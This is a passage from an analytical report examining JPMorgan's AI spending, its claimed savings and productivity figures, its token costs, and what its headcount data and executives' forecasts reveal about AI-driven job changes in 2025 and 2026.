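### Job cuts at other banks

If AI lets a bank do the same work with fewer people, its headcount may fall. Goldman Sachs told staff in autumn 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would constrain headcount, and Citigroup said in January 2026 that the technology would replace some roles, according to Tremayne-Pengelly. Goldman could constrain headcount by hiring more slowly, whereas Citigroup was talking about existing roles. JPMorgan was more specific in 2025, forecasting that AI could help it cut headcount by at least 10% in several divisions.

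Mousavizadeh and Matthew Kaminski, a senior adviser at Evident, are more optimistic about jobs. In January 2026 they wrote in *Davos to AI* that the banks that "lean in most on AI" were increasing their headcounts, and they agreed with Michael Roberts of HSBC that AI would not cause "massive layoffs". But growing banks can more easily afford to invest in AI, so their growth does not show that AI creates jobs. Capital One, the bank with the highest proportion of AI staff, bought the credit card company Discover in May 2025, and a takeover adds employees to the buyer without creating jobs.

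The 50 banks increased their AI staff from 70,000 to more than 90,000 in the year before the 2025 Index. These are mostly specialist jobs, and a bank can create them while cutting its operations staff.

Job cuts would be a poor measure of which bank is ahead in AI. A bank that cuts 5% of its jobs may have used AI well, or it may have lost business and blamed AI. Another bank could get the same productivity gains from AI but keep all its employees to serve more customers.

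### How far ahead JPMorgan is

Tremayne-Pengelly's description is reasonable if it refers to how much JPMorgan has invested in AI and how much it has disclosed about that investment. The bank has the largest AI workforce and has led the main industry ranking since the ranking began. Its size explains much of this, since it has a smaller share of AI specialists than Capital One and spends about as much on technology per employee as Bank of America. No common measure of output or cost shows that AI has made JPMorgan's employees more productive than those of its rivals.

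## What has the bank gained from AI, and how does it know?

In October 2025, Dimon told Bloomberg TV that JPMorgan spent $2 billion a year developing AI and saved about the same amount, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan’s Dimon Says AI Cost Savings Now Match Money Spent* (2025). He had given the same figures at a conference in June. The bank has since explained part of how it counts the benefit, and its explanation implies that cost savings make up no more than half of the roughly $2 billion he said it saved.

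### Technology spending and AI spending

AI accounts for about a tenth of what JPMorgan spends on technology. The technology budget for 2026 is about $19.8 billion, 10% more than in 2025, and also covers software contracts, cloud computing, hardware and engineers' salaries. Cyber Daily's *AI eliminated 30–40% of staff in some JPMorgan units, says CEO* (2026) reported that the bank was spending $20 billion on AI in 2026 alone, but that is roughly the bank's entire technology budget. AI spending may well have passed $2 billion in 2026. According to the news aggregator Particle News, Dimon told analysts that AI spending would rise but was not the main reason for the bank's growing expenses.

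Slides from the February 2026 investor event, in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2026), show why the technology budget is growing by $1.9 billion. Major projects, including AI, blockchain and geographic expansion, add about $1.2 billion. Higher prices and volumes add about the same amount, and efficiencies subtract $0.6 billion. Barnum told analysts that AI-related shortages were also pushing up the price of computer memory.

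It is hard to tell what the $2 billion covers. Fortune (2025) reported that about 2,000 people at the bank worked on AI. That would be $1 million per person, so the total would have to include a lot besides pay. Evident counted about four times as many AI staff, or $250,000 per person, in which case the $2 billion could be mostly salaries.

The total may leave out some of the cost of AI. Models need data in a usable form, and Dimon said in October 2025 that the bank spends a lot preparing it. "We're not measuring how much it costs," he added, as quoted in Fortune's *Jamie Dimon’s worldview* (2025).

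### Savings or revenue?

News reports generally described the $2 billion benefit as savings, and Dimon encouraged this. In the interview he said the bank had reduced headcount and saved time and money, and spoke of "about $2 billion of actual cost savings", as quoted by Global Advisors, a consultancy.

Four months later, a footnote in the bank's slides defined the benefits of AI more broadly. It counted estimated revenue growth, lower costs, and savings from reduced risk, such as less fraud, if they were directly attributable to AI. Revenue is the largest of these. If cost savings alone came to $2 billion, the extra revenue would be even larger, and the total would be more than $4 billion. More likely, $2 billion was the total and Dimon was speaking loosely. In that case cost savings are at most $1 billion, and only some of that would come from employing fewer people. Revenue gains can be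 very valuable to the bank without displacing anyone, as when a marketing model sells more credit cards.

Shibu (2025), in *JPMorgan Chase Is Saving $2 Billion a Year Using AI*, wrote that the investment had "already paid for itself". But if annual benefits equal annual spending, the bank's net gain for the year is about zero. The return may be better than that, because some of the money builds systems that will be useful for years. However, models need maintenance, and the bank would lose some of the benefit if it stopped spending. Even the full $2 billion is only about 1% of the bank's 2025 revenue of $186 billion.

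JPMorgan has been more careful with the figure in its formal reporting. *Listen for the AI number on next week's bank calls* (Maricic, 2026) found that the bank had not given it on any of its 13 earnings calls since mid-2023. On one of those calls, in October 2025, the month of Dimon's interview, Barnum told analysts that savings from AI were "hard to prove". But this reticence is normal for the industry. Maricic's team examined 919 earnings calls by 60 financial companies and found that only one company had given a specific dollar figure for its gains from AI. Maricic runs a company that helps financial institutions get more for their AI spending, so he benefits commercially from doubts about the returns.

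Bank of America has claimed a better return than JPMorgan. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told a conference in September 2026 that 130 to 140 AI projects had cost $400 million and produced $800 million in benefits. He was describing a list of projects, whereas Dimon's $2 billion of spending includes work from which JPMorgan expects no measurable benefit. Leaving such work out improves a bank's ratio of benefits to costs.

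When analysts pressed Dimon for more detail on what the bank spends on AI and what it gains, he told them "Trust me," according to Particle News, and declined to give a breakdown because competitors might use it.

### The net present value test

At the February event, Wells Fargo analyst Mike Mayo asked Dimon what scorecard the bank used for AI and technology, and suggested revenue per employee. The bank would have looked good on that measure, because revenue grew by almost 8% in 2025, excluding a one-time gain on Visa shares the year before, while total headcount barely changed. But JPMorgan also had record trading revenue, which depends heavily on how active the markets are, so the increase is weak evidence that AI helped.

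Dimon pointed to the bank's estimates of the net present value of its AI projects. A project's net present value is its future gains in today's money minus its costs. Later gains count for less, because the bank could have invested the money in the meantime. Suppose an AI tool costs $10 million now and will save $3 million a year for five years. The savings total $15 million, but if the bank discounts them by 10% a year, they are worth about $11.4 million today. The net present value is therefore about $1.4 million, and the project is worth doing. If the tool turns out to save only $2.5 million a year, the net present value is about minus $0.5 million.

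A fairly small error in the estimated savings can thus change whether a project appears worthwhile, and all the benefits JPMorgan counts are hard to estimate. To value a marketing model, the bank needs to know how many customers would have accepted the offer anyway, and to value a fraud model, how much criminals would have stolen under the old system. Avoided costs, such as the pay of employees the bank would otherwise have hired, never appear in its accounts.

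Companies can test some of these estimates, for example by keeping a random group of customers on the old marketing model and comparing their purchases with everyone else's. Dimon did not say whether JPMorgan does this, or how often it checks a project's results against the forecast that justified it. He said technology projects had "always been" the hardest thing to measure.

The bank doesn't apply the test to everything. At the June 2025 conference, Dimon said it calculated returns on "a bunch of it, but not all of it", according to the transcript in *JPMorgan Chase at Morgan Stanley US Financials Conference* (2025). He gave the example of letting customers open accounts online. The bank saves time and gains some accounts but loses others, and the interest it earns changes too. Dimon thought six months of analysis would be a waste because customers would want the service anyway. He preferred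 to save the analysis for large investments that might not pay off.

This is a sensible way to run a bank, but it makes the overall return harder to judge. The bank doesn't count the vaguer benefits of generative AI, so it may underestimate the total benefit. If the $2 billion of spending leaves out the cost of preparing data, the bank also underestimates the cost. These omissions would skew the estimated return in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

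### Four hours a week

LLM Suite is the most important benefit the bank leaves out. Dimon told Mayo that its 150,000 weekly users "think they're saving four hours a day". JPMorganChase corrected "day" to "week" in its transcript, which cuts the claimed saving to a fifth.

The corrected figure is still large. If 150,000 people each save four hours a week, they save 600,000 hours in total. At 40 hours per job, that equals 15,000 full-time jobs, or about 4.7% of the bank's employees at the end of 2025. If each of those jobs cost the bank $100,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the time would be worth $1.5 billion a year. Adding that to the official estimate of AI's benefit would raise the estimate from $2 billion to $3.5 billion.

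Dimon has good reason to be cautious about counting the four hours as a gain. He said they are not included in any net present value and that the bank does not see them "in terms of reduced headcount".

The four hours are the users' own estimate. An employee has to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and may forget the time spent rewriting a prompt or checking the answer. Some of the tasks would never have been done without AI. An employee who asks for a summary of a 40-page report might otherwise have skipped it, in which case the summary took time instead of saving it.

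Real savings can also be too scattered for the bank to cut a job. Ten employees who each save four hours a week, or 48 minutes a day, free the equivalent of one full-time job, but the bank can cut a job only if nine of them can take over the tenth person's work. This is easiest when they all draw on the same queue of cases, as operations staff often do. It is much harder when they have different clients and skills, like a lawyer in London and a banker in New York.

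Saved time may not produce more output, either. A banker who drafts a presentation in half the time may spend the saved time improving it, or may wait just as long as before for a manager to approve it. If AI makes documents easier to write, colleagues may have more of them to read. Some employees will finish work earlier. The bank could benefit from some of these results, for example if better presentations win it business, but none of them would lower its costs.

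The figure of 15,000 jobs is therefore best understood as an upper estimate of the working time LLM Suite has freed, if users' guesses are about right, and not as a forecast of job cuts.

### What the bank has measured

The February slides also contain productivity figures that do not depend on employees' impressions. They compare 2025 with 2024.

| Measure | What it covers | Change |
|---|---|---|
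| Accounts per operations employee | Consumer bank | Up 6% |
| Unit cost of fraud | Fraud losses and direct expenses in the consumer bank, per $100 of sales | Down 11% |
| Processing cost per account | Direct cost of processing statements and payments | Down 4% |
| Coding efficiency | Improvement due to AI, not defined further | Up more than 10% |

The bank also reported that the cost of a share trade fell and the number of transactions screened per employee rose, each by at least 19%. JPMorgan Chase attributes only the coding figure specifically to AI. AI may be one of several reasons for the other efficiency gains.

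Barnum singled out the accounts figure in his talk. Six percent more accounts per employee means the bank could handle the same accounts with 5.7% fewer operations staff. But the ratio rises whenever the number of employees falls, whatever the cause, and operations headcount across the bank fell by 4% in 2025, which alone would raise a ratio of this kind by about 4%. Barnum also said in the talk that management had discouraged hiring as the automatic response to a problem. A team that can't replace a departing colleague will handle more accounts per person, with or without AI. AI may have let managers hold back hiring by taking over some of the work, but we can't tell from the ratio how often that happened.

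The fall in fraud costs is probably more closely connected to AI, since fraud detection is one of the bank's oldest uses of it. The measure combines what criminals steal with what the bank spends directly on fraud, so it does not show whether the bank needed fewer people to review cases. It also leaves out the effect on honest customers. A bank can reduce fraud by declining more payments that look suspicious, including legitimate ones, and the measure does not count the inconvenience to those customers.

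Automating transaction checks does not necessarily reduce the need for staff by the same proportion. In the commercial and investment bank, manual checks per transaction fell by more than three quarters, but according to the February slides, the number of transactions screened per employee in the payments business rose by no more than 29% in 2025. The two figures may cover different years and teams, but employees who screen transactions also do work other than routine checks, and the cases that AI leaves for them are likely to be the difficult ones.

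The 10% gain is in coding, but engineers also plan, test, attend meetings and fix systems that fail. If writing code takes up 40% of their time and AI makes them 10% more efficient at it, they save less than 4% of their working week. The bank could be using a wider definition of coding, but readers can't tell because this is the only productivity measure on the slide without a footnote explaining it.

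Barnum said the bank had found about $600 million in technology efficiencies, "some of which are AI-related", according to JPMorganChase's transcript. The slide appears to put the AI-related share at about 25%, or $150 million, which is less than 1% of the technology budget. Barnum said the efficiencies allowed the bank to invest more than it otherwise could, so it is not keeping this money as profit.

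Dimon expects most of the gains from AI to go to customers eventually, because competitors will use it too.

### The cost of using AI

Generative AI costs money each time somebody uses it. Suppliers usually measure use in tokens, which are words or parts of words that a model reads or writes. An agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot because it may call a model dozens of times for one task. Chase's *Top Market Takeaways*, a commentary for the bank's customers, reported in July 2026 that suppliers were switching from a fixed price per user to charging by use, and that token prices had risen by more than 60% since December 2025.

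Zachery Anderson, the chief data and analytics officer of JPMorgan's payments division, said that some employees were "spending more on tokens than their salary", according to Semafor's *AI token costs are exceeding some employees’ salaries* (2026). Six weeks later, Barnum told analysts that the bank's token spending was "trivial". He expected it to accelerate in the second half of the year but remain trivial for 2026 as a whole, according to the transcript in Webull's *JPMorgan Chase Reports Q2 2026 Results* (2026).

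Both statements can be true. If 500 employees each used $200,000 worth of tokens a year, the bank would pay $100 million, or about 0.1% of its expenses. The same use by 50,000 employees would cost $10 billion, half the technology budget.

After this call, PYMNTS reported that the bank was advising workers to think twice about using AI. The remarks it quoted from Barnum are milder. He said employees did not need the newest and most expensive model to summarize an analyst's report, and that the bank should "use the right model for the right purpose", including open-source models where appropriate. His advice was more about which model to use than how often to use one. The bank could have LLM Suite send simple requests to a cheaper model without asking employees to change their habits.

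*AI Ozempic* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) reported that other banks were also trying to cut their token use that summer. Higher prices can change which tasks are worth giving to AI. If a tool saves $1.00 of an employee's time on each document and uses $0.70 of tokens, the bank gains 30 cents. After a 60% price increase, the tokens cost $1.12 and the bank loses 12 cents per document, unless a cheaper model can do the job.

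## What has happened to jobs at the bank so far?

JPMorgan's headcount kept rising while AI took over some of its work. At the end of June 2026, the bank employed 3,400 (1.1%) more people than a year earlier. Two weeks later, Dimon said some of the bank's units had cut their staff by 30% to 40%.

JPMorgan Chase publishes its headcount with its quarterly results.

| End of | Employees | Change from previous quarter |
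|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 317,160 | |
| September 2025 | 318,153 | +993 |
| December 2025 | 318,512 | +359 |
| March 2026 | 320,079 | +1,567 |
| June 2026 | 320,560 | +481 |

The bank's business grew much faster than its workforce. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, average loans and card spending each rose by 10%, and the number of customers using its mobile apps rose by 6%. AI may have helped the bank handle the extra business, but much of it would have needed few extra staff even without AI. A computer can process a $110 payment as easily as a $100 one, and a customer who deposits a check by phone doesn't need a branch employee.

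The workforce had also grown before 2025. In JPMorgan Chase's *2026 Company Update Transcript* (2026), Barnum says the bank needed more office space because of "the headcount growth over the past few years".

### Fewer people in operations, more with clients

Within the total, some types of job shrank while others grew. JPMorgan Chase's *Company Update 2026* (2026), the slides for the February 2026 event, shows that the number of operations staff fell by about 4% and support staff by about 2% between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Over the same period, the number of employees who deal with clients or bring in revenue grew by about 4%. Barnum told analysts that some technology roles had also grown, "very modestly".

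Changes like these can cancel out. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank has 100,000 client-facing employees, 75,000 operations staff and 50,000 support staff. With the same percentage changes, it would gain 4,000 client-facing jobs and lose 3,000 in operations and 1,000 in support. Its headcount would stay the same, even though 4,000 jobs had disappeared.

The people who held the old jobs may not be able to take the new ones. Someone who processes fraud claims may not be able to become a private banker, or may not live near the office that is hiring. The new jobs probably also pay more on average. Compensation in the consumer bank rose by 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and the bank cited higher pay for advisors and bankers as one reason the division's expenses rose. Ordinary pay rises will explain some of the increase, but JPMorgan is clearly not reducing its total wage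 bill.

AI is a plausible cause of the fall in operations jobs, since it has taken over some of the staff's routine checks. However, banks have been automating this kind of work for decades, and headcount would fall in the same way if ordinary software had removed the work.

Barnum said the bank had budgeted for more technology staff in 2026 because its businesses wanted additional products and features, even though software engineers are among the bank's heaviest users of AI. When software becomes cheaper to write, a company may decide to write more of it. There is less reason to expect similar growth in operations, because customers determine how many fraud claims and address changes the bank has to process.

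A 4% fall in operations staff can happen without layoffs. If 1,000 people in a department of 10,000 resign or retire in a year and the department hires only 600 replacements, it shrinks by 4%. The 400 outsiders it would otherwise have hired lose out, probably without knowing it.

### "Living within our means"

In 2025 JPMorgan had a policy that management called "living within our means". It was meant to discourage managers from "automatically hiring people as the default response to any given problem or opportunity", though raising revenue remained the priority. Barnum said it was not "a crude hiring freeze" or a cap on expense growth.

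Under such a policy, a manager with a growing backlog has to consider other solutions before asking for another employee. The team might drop an unnecessary check, improve its software, borrow somebody from a quieter team or use AI. The policy gives managers a reason to adopt AI, but it can also reduce headcount without AI. Barnum presented the shift from operations and support to client-facing roles as the result of this policy, not of AI.

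The bank had acknowledged in October 2025 that it could not easily separate the two. On the earnings call where Barnum called savings from AI hard to prove, management also said it would keep using traditional discipline on expenses and headcount growth, according to the Chinese-language summary in Statementdog's *摩根大通 (JPM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). It expected the benefits of AI to appear gradually as slower growth in expenses. If managers limit hiring first and then find ways to cope, a smaller workforce results partly from their decision and does not show how much work AI can do.

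Hiring restraint also meant that some jobs were never created. Without the 6% rise in accounts per operations employee in 2025, the consumer bank would have needed another 600 people for every 10,000 operations staff it had. Nobody was displaced from those jobs, but people could have applied for them. If AI's main effect is to let a growing bank avoid hiring, counting layoffs will miss most of that effect.

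The bank took what Barnum called "a more flexible approach" for 2026. It would still look for productivity gains, but it saw good opportunities for new products and was willing to hire people to build them. He added that management was not running the bank for "short-term operating leverage", where revenue grows faster than expenses.

Headcount did grow faster after that, rising by 2,048 in the first half of 2026 compared with 1,352 in the second half of 2025. The difference is only about 700 people, or 0.2% of the workforce, so it may have little to do with the policy. Still, the faster growth is a reason not to treat the slow growth of 2025 as the start of a steady decline caused by AI.

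### The units that shrank by 30% to 40%

The figure in The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs* comes from the bank's earnings call of 14 July 2026. According to the article, when an analyst asked when AI would slow the growth of the bank's expenses, Dimon replied, "You don't uniquely benefit from AI." He said that if a bank could keep the savings from technology for itself, "our margins would be 80 percent today because of computerisation".

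When pressed on whether AI would make the bank leaner, Dimon said it would bring large efficiency gains and some job cuts. A summary of the second-quarter earnings call in Statementdog's *摩根大通 (JPM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) says that some departments had already cut staff by 30% to 40%, and that most of the employees could move to other positions. People Matters, a human resources publication, quoted him second-hand as saying, "Most of those workers were offered other jobs elsewhere."

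In February, Dimon said that AI had displaced people at the bank, but he did not say how many. His July statement is more informative but still hard to interpret, because he did not name the units or say how many people had worked in them. A unit could be a team of 20 or a department of several thousand. He also did not say how long the reductions took. A 40% reduction over five years might need no layoffs, while the same reduction in six months would be the kind of shock he warned about at Davos.

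It is also unclear how much of the reduction AI caused, because a percentage for the whole reduction does not separate AI's effect from other causes. Dimon was answering a question about AI, so listeners naturally took AI to be the cause. But a unit that processes mortgages, for example, might introduce AI in a year when fewer people are buying homes. If its workload falls by 20% and its staff by 40%, AI might account for about half the reduction. If customers also start doing more for themselves in the bank's app, AI's share is smaller.

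Saying that "most" affected employees were "offered" other jobs also leaves open how many stayed at the bank. If the bank offered jobs to 60% of them and half accepted, 70% of those affected would still have left. The Statementdog summary says only that employees could transfer, not that they did.

The Next Web's headline referred to "some JPMorgan divisions", which could mislead readers because "division" suggests a large business such as the consumer bank. If a business with 50,000 employees lost 40% of them, 20,000 jobs would disappear, or more than 6% of the bank's total. Since the bank's headcount rose, it would have had to add more than 20,000 jobs elsewhere. "Units" or "departments" is a safer description.

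Operations staff fell by about 4% in 2025, which allows another rough check. This check assumes that all the heavily affected units were in operations, that all the cuts came that year, and that the rest of operations stayed the same size. The affected units would then have employed about 10% of operations staff at the start of the year if each shrank by 40%, or about 13% if each shrank by 30%. These assumptions are probably not exactly right, because some of the cuts may have come in 2026 or outside operations, and other operations teams may have grown. But the calculation suggests that cuts of 30% to 40% were far from typical of operations as a whole in 2025.

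### Why the total barely moves

Even a severe cut in one unit barely changes the headcount of a bank this large. Suppose AI allows a unit of 500 people to cut 40% of its jobs, or 200. If all 200 people leave the bank rather than move to other jobs there, a total headcount of 318,500 falls by 0.06%, to 318,300.

If 150 of the 200 move to newly created jobs at the bank and 50 leave, the total may fall by only 50, or less than 0.02%. If the 150 fill existing vacancies instead, the bank will hire 150 fewer people from outside, and its headcount will end up 200 lower than it would have been. The bank can therefore keep employees by moving them internally and still have fewer jobs than it otherwise would have. JPMorgan fills thousands of roles each year, "a large share" of them internally, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Chief operating officer letter 2025*.

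The bank added an average of 850 employees per quarter in the year to June 2026, so normal hiring would easily hide the loss of 200 jobs. It would take about 16 such units, with every displaced employee leaving the bank, to reduce total headcount by 1%. Dozens of teams could be changing drastically while the reported quarterly headcount kept rising.

The total is also too insensitive to show that many such units exist. Dimon's statement could be true whether there are three small teams or fifty. Finding out would require the number of jobs the bank eliminated and the number of people who moved, left or joined, and JPMorgan has not published those figures.

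### Layoffs and layoff notices

Miami Herald's *How many employees does JPMorgan Chase have in 2026* (2026) reported that the bank had not announced any major company-wide layoffs in 2026. With more than 300,000 employees, the bank could still have laid people off in one department or city without making a company-wide announcement.

Unlike many of its rivals, JPMorgan also flagged no cost cuts in the autumn for the rest of 2026. After third-quarter results, Butcher's *Only Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Nomura didn't mention cost cuts* listed the savings that other large banks still planned. Barclays, for example, expected to spend about $400 million in the fourth quarter on measures that included removing 5,000 jobs, 60% of them in support functions. JPMorgan's lack of similar plans is weak evidence about AI, however, because a bank with strong revenue has less need to cut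 costs, and JPMorgan's growth gives it more places to put displaced staff.

Layoff notices are another possible source of evidence. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. New York has its own, stricter rules, and its form includes a question about whether automation was a cause.

But the kind of change Dimon described could easily fall outside the law. Employers generally must give federal notice when at least 500 people at one site lose their jobs, or when at least 50 do and they make up a third of the site's workforce. Closing a whole unit can also require notice if 50 people lose their jobs. The unit in the earlier example cuts 200 of its 500 jobs and finds other work for 150 people. If it shares a building with 2,500 other employees, laying off the remaining 50 would be far below the threshold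 for notice. If the unit cuts all 200 jobs through attrition, it has no layoffs to report.

Another weakness of New York's question is that employers answer it themselves. A company that reorganizes a department, adopts new software and cuts its budget in the same year can reasonably describe the layoffs as a restructuring, and it may prefer that to blaming automation. A notice that cites automation would therefore be good evidence of displacement, but the lack of any mention would show very little.

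### Branches, deals and markets

Headcount has grown for reasons unrelated to AI, and this growth could easily outweigh the jobs AI removes. JPMorgan planned to open more than 160 branches in over 30 US states in 2026. If each new branch needs eight employees, a figure chosen only for illustration, 160 branches would add 1,280 jobs, minus any lost to branch closures. That would offset six cuts of the size in the example above.

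Financial markets also affect jobs at the bank. Investment banking fees rose by 30% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and trading revenue rose by 35%. Both businesses need front-office staff, who deal with clients and bring in revenue. In AllMind's *Q2 2026 JPMorgan Chase & Co Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of the July call, Barnum lists "growth in front office hiring" among the reasons expenses rose by 15%.

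This growth may not last. Butcher reported that JPMorgan's pipeline of deals had slowed in the second half of September, and that Dimon compared it to an accordion because it can expand or contract suddenly. If markets turn and the bank cuts bankers, its headcount could fall even in a year when AI displaces nobody. Changes in total headcount, including the recent growth, therefore don't show whether AI has eliminated jobs.

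Acquisitions can raise headcount without creating any jobs, because the buyer takes on people who already worked elsewhere. Dimon said on the July call that the bank had "done a bunch of deals this year", but did not say how many employees came with them. Some of the 2,048 people added in the first half of 2026 may be transfers from other companies. JPMorgan has also agreed to take over the Apple Card business, but does not expect to acquire the accounts until around the end of 2027. Until then, the deal mainly creates work for staff preparing the bank's systems. Afterwards, it will bring more customers for operations staff to serve.

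Moving work between countries can displace people without changing the bank's total headcount. The Miami Herald reports that JPMorgan has hubs in India, Singapore, Britain and Latin America that support digital banking, payments and commercial banking. If the bank moved 200 jobs from Ohio to India, its worldwide headcount would stay the same. If it gave the work to an outside contractor instead, headcount would fall by 200, just as it would if AI took over the work.

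The bank is also growing abroad. Dimon said on the July call that its British digital bank had roughly 2.5 to 3 million customers and that its new German business was doing better than expected. The bank's job total includes positions in London and Berlin, but few displaced workers in Ohio could take them.

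## What has the bank said will happen to its jobs?

JPMorgan's executives have made at least six predictions about the bank's jobs since May 2025. Some cover one type of work and others the whole bank.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Prediction | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Marianne Lake, to investors | Operations staff in the consumer bank fall by 10% | Five years | Business grows by 25% or more |
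| November 2025 | Dimon, on CNN | Total headcount holds steady or rises | As the bank rolls out AI | The bank does "a good job" |
| January 2026 | Dimon, at Davos | Total headcount falls | Five years | None |
| April 2026 | Jennifer Piepszak, to shareholders | Headcount falls in certain jobs | None | None |
| May 2026 | Dimon, to the press | AI reduces the bank's jobs; it hires more AI staff and fewer of some bankers | None | None |
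| July 2026 | Dimon, at a public summit | Headcount "won't go down" | None | The bank uses AI to do more, not to save money |

### The 10% forecast for operations staff

Lake, who then ran the consumer bank, made the most precise forecast at JPMorgan's investor day on 19 May 2025. She expected that division's operations headcount to fall by 10% over five years while its business grew by at least 25%, according to Quartr's *JPMorganChase (JPM) Investor Day 2025 summary*. "I would take the over on this projection," she said, according to Business Insider, meaning she would bet on a bigger fall.

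Lake's forecast covered one kind of work within one division, which was narrower than some headlines suggested. *JPMorgan Chase Says AI Could Cut Headcount By 10% in Some Divisions* (Shibu, 2025) made it sound as though whole businesses would shrink.

To do 25% more business with 10% fewer people, each employee would have to handle about 39% more, or 6.8% more every year. Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase’s IT, AI bets* reported that accounts per operations employee had already risen by 25%. If that took five years, the number rose about 4.6% a year, so Lake was predicting markedly faster growth. She said AI had contributed to the earlier gain but that much of it was "good old-fashioned process automation and organizational efficiency", so AI will be only part of the reason if her forecast comes true.

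A fall of 10% over five years is about 2% a year, which most large employers could manage through attrition. Dimon made a similar point to staff at a town hall earlier in 2025, when he said "attrition is your friend" and encouraged them to welcome AI.

JPMorgan's headcount had grown by more than 23% in five years, from 256,981 at the end of 2019 to more than 317,000 at the end of 2024, and Barnum suspected that this had made the bank less efficient. He asked managers to "resist headcount growth where possible" as part of "living within our means", Banking Dive reported. The bank did not present investors with a plan that day to shrink its overall workforce.

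### Steady, higher or fewer?

Dimon's forecasts for the whole bank are harder to reconcile. In an interview CNN broadcast on 5 November 2025, during a wave of job cuts at other employers, he said JPMorgan's headcount would probably hold steady or rise if "we do a good job". He added, "We always redeploy," according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan CEO Sees Headcount Steady Despite AI* (2025). Eleven weeks later in Davos, he guessed that the bank would have fewer employees in five years.

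The simplest explanation for the difference between the two forecasts is that Dimon changed his guess. Both could still come true if he had a shorter period in mind on CNN. Headcount might rise until 2028, for example, and then fall below its starting point by 2031, but he did not describe any such path. The condition he gave on CNN doesn't explain the difference, because he would then have been predicting in Davos that his own bank would do a bad job. He took questions from analysts in February and again in July 2026, but he did not explain the difference, and nobody asked him to.

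Dimon may not have changed his mind by much. On the July call, he said about 150,000 people worked in the bank's operating centers and call centers, according to Webull's transcript. That would leave about 170,000 employees in other jobs. If the centers lost 10% of their jobs over five years, or 15,000, the rest of the bank would have to grow by 1.7% a year to replace them. If the centers shrank by 4% a year, the rate at which operations staff fell in 2025, they would lose nearly 28,000 jobs over five years, and the rest of the bank would have to grow by about 3.1% a year.

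Dimon's 150,000 is a round number and may include people whom the bank does not count as operations staff. But the example shows that a difference of one or two percentage points in annual growth can decide whether total headcount rises or falls. Someone who expects AI to remove many operations jobs could therefore predict either outcome, depending on how well they expect the rest of the business to do.

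### "The goal is not fewer headcount"

Piepszak wrote in her letter to shareholders of 6 April 2026 that "the goal is not fewer headcount", though this "will likely be the outcome in certain jobs". She did not forecast the bank's total headcount. She said productivity gains would free up capacity, which the bank would "reinvest" in growth. In other words, if AI saves a team a fifth of its time, the bank would rather give the team more work than cut a fifth of its jobs.

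This is compatible with Lake's forecast and with either of Dimon's, because a company can end up with fewer employees without aiming to. The prediction about "certain jobs" was also safe by April, since the bank's operations and support staff had both shrunk the year before.

In May, Dimon again said AI would reduce the number of jobs at the bank, in comments to Bloomberg reported by the Miami Herald. Speaking from Shanghai that month, he said he expected the bank to hire "more AI people and fewer bankers in certain categories" and that AI would make the bankers more productive. The quotation comes from a report in *The Independent*, copied on the blog Eville Times (2026).

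Later reports tended to leave out the phrase "in certain categories". For example, The Next Web wrote in July that the bank would probably hire fewer bankers and more AI specialists, which sounds like a decline in bankers generally. "Bankers" includes people who open accounts in branches, manage rich families' money and advise companies on takeovers, and AI may affect these jobs very differently.

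Dimon expected some growth in jobs that deal with clients. *I Think It Will Reduce Our Jobs*, a post on the financial blog ZeroHedge (Durden, 2026), quotes him as saying that if back-office jobs disappear, "we need more front office jobs to cover more ...". The bank reported the same shift for 2025. But it will need more bankers only if it wins more clients or decides to give existing ones more attention.

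JPMorgan was recruiting some of its AI specialists from rivals. *JPMorgan poaches Nomura's international AI strategy chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that in June the bank was hiring Tahir Zafar, the international head of AI strategy at the Japanese bank Nomura, to work under another former Nomura executive in Asia. Senior appointments like this add few jobs. Evident estimated that JPMorgan had about 8,000 AI staff in 2025, and increasing that number by half would add only 4,000 jobs, a little over 1% of the bank's workforce.

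### "Stop being breathless"

On 15 July 2026, at the Pennsylvania summit where he told people to "stop being breathless", Dimon returned to a more optimistic forecast. According to Fox Business, he said a company that becomes more efficient can either save money by using fewer people or keep its staff and give customers "better stuff quicker". He said he leaned towards the second, and that "the headcount won't go down because I want to make you happier".

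This argument works better for software engineers, who can start on the next project, than for operations staff, whose workload depends on customers. A team that processes fraud claims could answer each claim sooner, but eventually there would be no waiting time left to remove.

Competition may also limit the choice. Dimon has said that customers will receive most of the benefit of AI because every bank will use it. If that benefit is better service, JPMorgan may need all its employees. But if rivals cut staff and use the savings to offer cheaper loans or higher interest on deposits, JPMorgan may have to cut its own costs to keep up.

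Dimon's tone changed considerably. In October 2025 he told people to "stop sticking their head in the sand" (Gerut, 2025, *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says AI will eliminate jobs*). Nine months later he complained that "we're kind of scaring the whole world", although he had raised the prospect of civil unrest in January. One can take a risk seriously without panicking, and he wanted people to plan on both occasions. But his forecast for the bank also changed. In May he expected AI to reduce its jobs, and eight weeks later he said headcount would not go down.

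### Does the message depend on the audience?

Dimon gave very different impressions on consecutive days in July. On the 14th, he told analysts that he expected "huge efficiency in certain parts of the company" and that the change would be "dramatic". He also said that some areas had cut jobs by 30% or 40%. At the summit on the 15th, he said that AI had "reduced jobs a little bit" in some areas and had "created a lot of jobs in our company", but gave no figure for either.

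Both accounts could be accurate, because deep cuts in a few small teams affect only "a little bit" of a bank with 320,000 employees. But the investors heard how deep the cuts were while the public audience heard that they were minor, so anyone who heard only one account would have a poor idea of what Dimon thinks.

The audience does not explain the whole pattern. Dimon made his two most optimistic forecasts to the American public, on CNN and beside a senator, but his Davos forecast was also public. The questions also differed. In Davos, Minton Beddoes asked directly whether the bank would have fewer employees in five years, which made it harder for him to answer in general terms about AI and jobs.

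In February 2026 Barnum told investors that the bank had also budgeted for more technology staff. On the July call, Saul Martinez of HSBC asked whether banks could operate with a much leaner structure, citing the payments company Block, which had cut 40% of its workforce and argued that AI made this possible. Dimon said the bank might use AI in some areas to "accelerate" work it already wanted to do, and he told the summit much the same the next day. He gave no target for the bank's total headcount. On costs, he said only that expense growth might slow in 2027 or 2028.

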